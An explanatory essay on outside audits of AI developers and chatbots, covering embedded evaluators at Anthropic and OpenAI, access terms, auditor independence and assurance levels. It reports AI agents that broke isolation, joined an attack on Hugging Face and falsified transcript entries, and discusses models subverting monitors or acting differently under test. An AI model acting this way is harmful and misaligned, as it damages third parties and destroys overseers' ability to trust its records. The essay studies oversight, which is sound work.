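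Jurkovic and colleagues also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. These doubts are compatible with their view that the risk was low. Even when a model is safe, a test provides little evidence of that if it would probably have given a reassuring result for a misaligned model too. Evaluation awareness, for example, can make a test uninformative in this way.

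After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version could not have made that correction. The reviewers still depended on Anthropic's choice of examples, because they saw its written account but not the underlying transcripts. An auditor assessing the companion chatbot's crisis filter should therefore ask for every known case the filter missed, as well as the share it caught.

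Reviewing a company's argument can have an effect even without access to all the data. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section on AI that automates research in Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to publish a revised version. Cotra wants more of the evidence to be open. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that people can't develop safety standards while relying on judgements they can't examine.

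## What access have companies given outside auditors so far?

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final checkpoint, the saved copy that the company was about to release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, describes this practice and argues that it is not enough in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Companies treated the tests as a check on their own conclusions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), for example, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm claims about a model's abilities and safeguards, or to add evidence to them.

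Two tests by METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, show how limited this access was. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks through the API. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. For a summary published on 1 September, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to Claude Mythos 5.1, with the model's reasoning visible. But METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

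When a model passes nearly every test that outsiders can set, they learn little about what it can't do from more hours on the API, and they then depend on what the company knows.

Apollo Research argues for going further because a model can do damage inside the company long before its release, the risk depends partly on the company's procedures, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The first two reasons are strong for risks inside an AI company but weaker for the broadband company's support chatbot, where an auditor would mostly want to test the finished product.

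### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark began communicating with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate while its own inquiry was still under way. Two came from METR and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and answered seven specific questions about what the agents did and why. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

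The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Their report therefore provides good evidence about the agents' behaviour but little about whether OpenAI responded well.

The original plan was for two days on site at the end of July. In their first report to OpenAI, the investigators raised questions about how the company had put together the data, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. They pointed out gaps in their second report, and OpenAI invited them back again in mid-August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. On that last visit, they learned that a label that appeared throughout the agents' messages was an agent's name, not a phase of a project as they had thought.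 If the investigation had ended after two days, they would have had less data and might have published that mistake.

The three investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. To read every transcript in the six days, each investigator would have had to finish one about every seven minutes, eight hours a day. The transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment, in line with its standard policy, but it accepted free API credits, of which the investigators estimate they used about $400,000 worth. Few outside auditors could afford that, so even an unpaid investigation of this size depends on the company providing free credits.

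The data was also missing a small fraction of the relevant activity, and the agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, though always on a small scale. A chatbot that only writes replies has no obvious way to falsify its transcripts, but an agent with tools may have one. Auditors of such agents should compare at least a sample of the transcripts with records that the agents could not alter, such as logs from a separate server.

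OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI included more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They say OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

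Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies. They worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and they say this affected their judgement calls as they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. They stand by their substantive claims and consider the investigation an excellent precedent. Still, unlike redactions, milder wording chosen in the hope of being invited back is not visible to readers, and a better contract would not fully solve this problem.

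### The pledges of September 2026

The attack drew public attention to the risks of AI, and in September the leading companies promised outsiders much more access. In the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Altman said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems (NPR, 2026, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

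Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the companies' commitment as covering training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo welcomes the commitment but warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions.

Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) summarises the relevant pledge as a promise to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. On that wording, it is much weaker than Altman's pledge. A company could arguably keep it by paying a firm to test each model through the API for two weeks, which would not be employee-like access. The difference mattered in November, when OpenAI presented its new programme as fulfilling the Accord and, as Mowshowitz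 points out, did not mention Altman's pledge.

Later in September, OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. The principles include time for the company to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay makes sense for a security flaw, since publishing it early could help attackers, but it makes less sense for a finding that a company has already broken its own safety rules, because waiting can't undo the breach.

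Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. For outside evaluations more broadly, the AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that will assess OpenAI, plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work, which would give readers some of the context that Staufer and colleagues wanted from audit cards. Minimum conditions can protect evaluators in negotiations only if evaluators refuse work that falls short, or at least state publicly where it does.

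### METR, SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, which would let them watch models develop during training, follow decisions about deployment and talk directly to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. That figure is not a fee, so it doesn't show how much Accenture will earn from Anthropic.

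On 15 October, Anthropic said it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also named SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, as an evaluator, and said it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

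Anthropic says it takes this approach because it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and then give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. The company says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

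According to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can redact non-public information. The first major test of these terms came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

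That reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up research could also serve as instructions for a competitor. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusions. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

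Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, even though the reviewers' older terms gave the company a full veto. The November team had more protection and far better access, but the public saw less of its best evidence. This may well be a general pattern, because the evidence only insiders can see is often what a company most wants to keep secret.

Financial auditors don't publish all the evidence behind their opinions either, but they work to settled standards, so an investor has some idea of what an unqualified opinion means. Until embedded evaluators have such standards, readers have to rely mostly on the evaluator's reputation.

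### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. OpenAI says they will receive some of the same resources as its own researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. These include model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

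Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that developers use to align or control them. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, divides the work into four claims for Apollo to assess:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
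- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

This approach checks stated claims against evidence, so it is closer to an audit in the strict sense than an open-ended search for problems would be. But it also lets OpenAI influence the result by how it words the claims. For example, the third claim concerns attempts, so an auditor would have to decide whether a model that considered subverting a safeguard and then stopped had made an attempt.

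Apollo will publish two reports, with their methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. To protect OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, Apollo cannot publish a claim based only on an employee's account. If an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, such as from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

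METR's first assessment concerns OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. METR will look for misaligned behaviour during the run, including behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within the agreed limits, and can sample checkpoints and examine records of training, tests and monitoring. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which will test OpenAI's monitors.

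Goodfire, which develops tools for interpreting models' activations, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some. This looks like contract work to Mowshowitz. He has a point, because an audit should report to people who can't check the model for themselves, and Goodfire reports mainly to the people who built it. The work could still make the models safer.

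Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of an access agreement. Transluce staff will spend six weeks, from early December, examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviours such as deception and manipulation. They can use a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents from safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

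Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI can request redactions in the report, and Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models. If the tests worked well for a released model but missed deception in an internal one, the public report could describe only the first result. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the programme's purpose, since OpenAI says the first assessments focus on training and internal use. The committee will receive the complete findings, which is a real safeguard, but it is part of the organisation being assessed.

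### The terms side by side

| Arrangement | Scope | Duration | What the auditor can see | Payment | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August | Seven questions about the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack | Six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning; over 70,000 messages and files | None, but about $400,000 in free credits | OpenAI could redact non-public information; the investigators could describe their terms |
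| METR at Anthropic, from October | Risk assessments, including one on AI-accelerated research | Unclear | Employee-like access, including internal tools | Probably none, given METR's standard policy | No veto over conclusions; Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can say whether this matters |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Red-teaming, alignment and safeguards | Unclear; investment planned over five years | Access comparable to an employee's | Unclear | Unclear |
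| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert alignment or control | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records; approved staff | Unclear | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Unclear | Models' internal activations | Unclear | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings, after redaction |
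| METR at OpenAI, from November | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run; later, monitors | Unclear | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records | Probably none, given METR's standard policy | Public findings, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Quality of internal alignment tests | Six weeks | A handful of models with unedited reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | None; OpenAI pays for computing | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing public on internal-only models |

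Anthropic appears to have granted broader access than OpenAI, but OpenAI's assessors have disclosed more about their terms. The available information doesn't show what SecureBio is allowed to see or whether Accenture may publish a critical report. Broad access with unclear reporting rights may be less useful to the public than narrow access with clear rules.

### Access that falls short of the promise

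Transluce says its access to OpenAI is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Because Transluce participates in the programme and has a strong incentive to stay on good terms with the company, its statement seems enough to establish that at least this part of the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

Outside critics make the same complaint about the programme as a whole. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, a workplace chat tool. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their own blind spots. Internal messages could also help, and they have the advantage of not being written for auditors.

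Apollo may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. This makes it hard for an employee to report a problem to Apollo without OpenAI finding out.

OpenAI replied that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can get statements from the company about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Transluce says OpenAI has agreed to aim for a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access.

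These replies are reasonable for a pilot. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in screening who sees its most sensitive models, and Transluce says OpenAI can screen its staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. But the replies do not explain why Altman promised employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to run it and the assessors are credible, but he says it does not meet the commitment. The follow-up in 2027 should show whether the pilot was a first step towards the promised access or a retreat from it.

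People may also mistake access for evidence. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. The record so far supports this. Three investigators with over a thousand transcripts still had to rely on unreliable AI agents to read them, and the METR team at Anthropic saw confidential evidence that even Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret. An announcement that six evaluators have moved into a company's offices should not make anyone more confident that its models are safe until the evaluators publish their findings.

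Transluce says much the same about its own work, and warns that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of transparency, accountability and oversight. It plans to continue doing fully public research.

### The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they were worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators.

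After the November announcement, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors had employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI answered such criticism with its general statement about the programme, that it would deepen the relationships and help to establish best practices.

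NPR does not report OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, so its account does not show whether the company punished anyone for helping the evaluators or had good cause. Korbak's criticism of the November programme can be judged separately from the dismissals, and Transluce's description of its own access supports it.

Whatever the reasons, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators. An employee who answers an evaluator's question may not know which details are confidential, and the company may see the answer as a leak. Clear written rules about what staff may disclose, and to whom, would protect employees who follow them and give the company a fair way to deal with those who don't. OpenAI includes employee discussions among the protocols for its new programme, which may make future disputes easier to settle.

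### What about ordinary users?

None of the audit scopes the companies have specified includes consumers' conversations. OpenAI's assessors will examine training, internal tests, monitoring and the use of models inside the company. METR's November assessment of Anthropic concerned AI that speeds up AI research. These topics mostly concern catastrophic risk, which is understandable because the pledges followed a serious hacking incident.

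Two arrangements are more relevant to everyday harms. Transluce will check whether OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation, which could hurt someone who relies on a chatbot for advice. But the transcripts it will read come from training and tests, not from users. Accenture will test Anthropic's safeguards using its knowledge of how businesses use AI, so it might notice weaknesses that affect a company like the broadband provider. The provider's own system prompt and help pages would need a separate audit.

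Without a sample of real conversations, none of this would help much in checking the claim about the companion chatbot's crisis conversations. The announced assessments also don't test OpenAI's 2025 claim that it had sharply reduced inadequate replies in self-harm conversations.

Embedded assessments could cover such claims fairly easily. OpenAI has agreed to provide secure devices, workspace, redaction rules and a way to resolve disputes, and it already shows real conversations to contractors. If it let one of its assessors read a random sample of crisis conversations on the same premises, outsiders could check for the first time how its chatbot treats people in distress.

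## Who should carry out the audits?

OpenAI and Anthropic chose the evaluators they admitted in autumn 2026 and largely decided what those evaluators could see and publish. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) argues that outside scrutiny is independent only if the developer gives up some control over four decisions: who does the work and for what pay, which questions they ask, what they can see, and what happens to their findings. A company can give up control over one of these decisions and keep control over the rest. For example, METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it sees only what they agree to show it.

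None of the candidates does well on every count.

| Who audits | Access | Expertise | Incentives | Capacity | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company teams | The best | Know the product in detail | Their employer may not welcome bad news | Large | Weak outside the company |
| Paid audit firms | What the contract allows | Strong on procedures and security, uneven on AI | Want the client to hire them again | Can grow quickly | Depends on who supervises them |
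| Non-profit evaluators | What the company agrees to, recently a good deal | Strong on AI models, often in one field of risk | Want to keep their access | Small | Disputed because of their ties |
| Government bodies | Can be compulsory | Strong on national security, but must compete for AI staff | Answer to the public, but also to politicians | Slow to grow | Strong where people trust the government |
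| Academics, journalists and civil society groups | Mostly black-box tests and donated chats | Know particular subjects and affected groups | Seek findings that are new or newsworthy | Small and irregular | Independent of the company, but follow no common standard |

The White House favours letting the industry police itself. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports an official's argument that the companies have the most expertise. That is probably true, but expertise doesn't help if the employer suppresses the result. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites Google's dismissal of researchers on its own AI team who had criticised large language models, a technology that later became central to the company's plans. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. Rivals would have the expertise and little reason to be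 lenient, but each would have to reveal its secrets to a competitor.

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, and would let a lead auditor bring in law firms, accountants or security testers as needed. They consider a company's internal audit team too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance. The shortage of people is a serious obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on frontier AI evaluation at non-profits and government institutes. METR had 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research 15 to 20, and the UK's AI Security Institute more than 100 technical staff. METR and Apollo have each since supplied a team of six to work inside one company, which is a large commitment for organisations of that size.

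Civil society groups also lack guidance on how to audit. In interviews for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), one auditor from such a group wanted tools for examining something other than fairness, and another had been combining several existing standards into one.

### What nine other industries do

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) makes the most systematic argument for government auditors. It compares nine auditing regimes by who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. The regimes cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors.

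Government bodies did more of this work where possible harm to others was severe, the risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to check and the evidence was sensitive. The researchers call this combination criticality. In aviation, government bodies are heavily involved at every stage. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government judges the auditors.

From this pattern the researchers derive a procedure with three steps:

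1. Decide how critical the audit is. If it is critical, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do it. The company may choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large number of routine audits favours private firms.
3. Give the work to the type of auditor that fits both answers.

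Stein and colleagues assign grey-box and white-box tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, to public bodies and the experts they appoint. They rate these tests as critical because the risks are uncertain, the methods are not standardised, and the results could show an attacker how to misuse the model. A public body could also keep up with the number of audits, since few companies train the most advanced models.

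Governance audits mostly examine documents and procedures, much as they do in other industries. Black-box benchmark tests run largely automatically and reveal few secrets. The researchers would leave both, along with most security audits, to a private market in which a public body accredits the firms and penalises poor work.

The researchers acknowledge that their study describes how industries divide the work but doesn't assess how well the division performs. The study also leaves open how critical AI is. On a scale from 1 to 3 that averages all the features the researchers rated, accounting and radio devices score 1.43, nuclear cybersecurity scores 2.66, and advanced AI scores anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. Misjudging how critical AI is could leave a regulator far too large or too small, because overseeing an AI industry of its 2024 size would take 1,250 to 2,000 staff on the nuclear model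 and fewer than 30 on the accounting model. The researchers expect the regulator to need hundreds if the risks remain high and uncertain.

### Do the analogies hold for chatbots?

Stein and colleagues exclude audits of finished products, but their steps still lead to sensible answers for the two chatbots used as examples here. If the broadband company's chatbot misquotes a fee, the harm is modest and anyone can check the fee. There are also a great many such products. This resembles the case of radio devices, so a supervised private auditor should be enough.

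By contrast, the companion chatbot needs a critical audit by the study's criteria, even though testing the app takes only black-box access. A bad reply to someone in crisis could contribute to a death, clinicians disagree about which replies are harmful, and an auditor may have to filter millions of intimate conversations to measure how often harmful replies occur. For chatbots, the level of model access an audit requires is therefore a poor guide to who should carry it out.

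In nuclear security, the government is the natural body to trust with secrets, but audits of conversational AI involve users' private conversations. Many people would rather have a team of clinicians than a government agency read what they wrote about suicide. An auditor appointed by a public body but outside the government seems the best fit.

The analogy with aircraft is also weak because conversational AI systems can change much faster than certified aircraft. Copilot's handling of election questions, for example, changed sharply within months. If a regulator needs a year to recruit a team and plan an inspection, the behavior it set out to examine may have changed before the inspection begins.

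### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much it can establish, whoever carries it out. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier model developers. The level describes how confident the auditor can be, not how well the company did, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss | Rough cost |
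|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to one system, with some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents, interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its own release rules | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
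| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access, continuous monitoring, freedom to examine anything | The company carried out no large training run that it did not disclose | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, checks on hardware, surprise inspections by several teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

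They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. The cost figures are rough estimates.

Suppose the maker of the companion chatbot also trained the underlying model. An AAL-1 auditor could report that its tests produced no harmful replies, but would largely rely on the company's assurance that customers use the version it tested. An AAL-2 auditor would verify the version and repeat some of the company's tests. If staff had hidden a batch of bad conversations, probably only an AAL-3 auditor would find out.

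The levels make it harder to pass off a short test as a thorough one. Apollo Research's four months inside OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, but that level also covers the company's wider practices, and Apollo is investigating only one kind of misbehaviour. Several of the people who drew up the levels work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the scheme. Somebody else should therefore set the level that a law or a customer requires, though this conflict of interest doesn't make the scheme wrong.

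### When the company pays its auditor

The evidence against letting companies choose and pay their auditors comes mostly from other fields. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid by a central fund rather than by the firms they inspected. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick a lenient one. Auditors who hope to sell a client other services are also more lenient, and many people blame the accounting scandal at Enron partly on the consulting fees it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

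Auditors may well be more tempted to please the company when they audit chatbots than when they audit emissions, because they can choose the more generous of two reasonable scoring rules. A second inspector can expose a false emissions report by measuring the emissions again.

A company that pays for an audit can also control who reads the results. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. According to Raji and colleagues, the audit covered the documentation for one assessment and did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

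Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's pay must never depend on its findings, but they consider this insufficient because the auditor may still hope for more work. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and avoid depending on one client. Other professions often set the limit for one client at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. That limit would be hard to meet in frontier AI, where a specialist with five equal clients gets 20% of its fees from each.

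The proposal would require someone other than the audited company to pay for AAL-3 audits. The money could come from insurers, business customers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator. Insurers have a good reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they only care about harms that lead to claims, and someone who slowly becomes dependent on a companion chatbot may never make one. The proposal doesn't recommend a particular funding model because there is too little evidence, though it calls for progress by the end of 2026.

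### Auditors whom the company did not choose

Raji and colleagues argue that payment is only part of the problem. An audit may in practice be no different from an internal one if the company selects the auditor, sets the scope and access, and need do little about the findings. Companies also tend to ask the questions that matter to customers and regulators. A company that sells policing software, for example, thinks first of the police, while people the police stop may have different concerns. Similarly, the maker of a companion chatbot may check for harmful replies, while a youth charity might ask whether the chatbot discourages teenagers from logging off.

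Outsiders have found faults that official testers missed, which is one reason not to rely on government auditors alone. Until the Gender Shades audit by outside researchers, the US standards agency NIST did not measure demographic differences in its regular tests of face recognition. Some systems later proved up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

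The researchers propose a national system for reporting incidents, so that auditors know where to look. Complaints about nursing homes have predicted the results of later inspections. But people in poorer and minority neighbourhoods complain less about problems such as bad roads, and people in a mental health crisis may be just as unlikely to report a chatbot. An auditor who followed only the complaints would probably miss some of the worst cases.

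An oversight board would vet auditors, give them controlled access, and keep a register of their reports. The researchers would accredit campaign groups, law firms and journalists as well as academics, who may pursue novel results rather than what other people need to know. Quality would be a problem, as it is even among professionals. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made inspections more consistent, so accreditation could help if it includes both.

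The researchers make a strong case that companies should not pick their auditors, but a weaker one for how the alternative would work. They say that their evidence is selective and that the parts of their proposal may only work together, since access may be of little use to an auditor who isn't independent.

### A board to set the standards

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that choosing better auditors will not help much unless somebody keeps the standards up to date. In less than a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model, then the ability to read images, then an image generator, so a standard written for the original version would soon have been inadequate. Fixed limits also encourage companies to do no more than meet them. If a law allowed one harmful reply per 1,000 to users in crisis, a company might stop improving once it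 reached that rate.

They want a permanent board, including companies, auditors, regulators and the public, to set principles and revise the detailed guidance as systems change. They don't trust the industry to do this alone, which they compare to a business writing its own accounting rules. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It would inspect audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

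Without such a body, auditors might do no more than the law requires. Lam and colleagues warn that New York City's bias audit law gives auditors an incentive to meet its minimum rules on independence, whether or not those rules protect audit quality.

The proposals differ on how to handle a fault that the company fixes during the audit. Manheim and colleagues would have the auditor report it anyway, because a company that presents an unsafe system for audit has already failed to build a safe one. Brundage and colleagues allow for repairs before publication. Even when there is good reason to repair the fault first, the final report should mention it. Otherwise a company could use its auditor as a free testing service and receive a clean report every time.

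A board would only shift some of the conflicts of interest. The companies would have seats on the board and most of the technical knowledge, so they might come to dominate it. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave the board's funding and structure for the parties to settle.

### Three kinds of independence

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 on three separate counts, instead of using the usual label of independent or not. They wrote the scheme for AI agents, but the same problems arise in any chatbot audit that uses AI tools.

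| Grade | Who the auditor answers to | What the audit tools share with the system | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The people who run the system | The same model and supporting software | The system itself, which wrote the account |
| 1 | Another team in the same company | Some software, but a different version of the model | The company, which keeps the logs |
| 2 | An outside body that the company pays | At most a cloud provider; the model comes from another maker | Nobody without detection, once an outside witness has recorded it |
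| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor | No AI component | Nobody without detection, even while the system was producing it |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Suppose the maker of the companion chatbot hires an outside firm, which scores 2 for whom it answers to. The company's logs are tamper-evident and have an outside witness, which also scores 2. But the firm uses the chatbot's own underlying model to judge the replies, which scores 0, so the overall grade is 0. Although the firm is independent of the company's management, its judge may miss exactly the replies that the chatbot wrongly treated as safe.

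A second reviewer helps less if it shares the first one's weaknesses. If each misses a share *p* of harmful replies, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, both will miss a reply with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.1, that is 1% if the misses are unrelated and 10% if they always coincide, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. A group of *n* reviewers is equivalent to only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine judge models from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.44. Using judge models from different makers helps, but people still need to check the replies that matter most.

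In one theoretical model, an outside firm that uses the chatbot's own model finds and reports 8.9% of the faults it is worst at detecting, while an internal team with independent tools and the best evidence finds and reports 51.6%. These figures come from assumed values, not measurements, including the assumption that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds and an outside firm 90%. With the other assumptions unchanged, the internal team would have to suppress about nine in ten of its findings before the outside firm did better. The ranking therefore seems fairly robust to the assumed reporting rates, but it also depends on how often models from one family make the same mistakes.

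Using the lowest of the three grades as the overall score can mislead. The internal team scores 1 overall because it answers to the company, but in the model it finds more than an audit graded 2 on all three. Reports should therefore give all three grades, as Ghanem and Al-Bander require. They also want auditors to state what each record covers, because a tamper-proof log can score full marks and still leave out every chat that users deleted.

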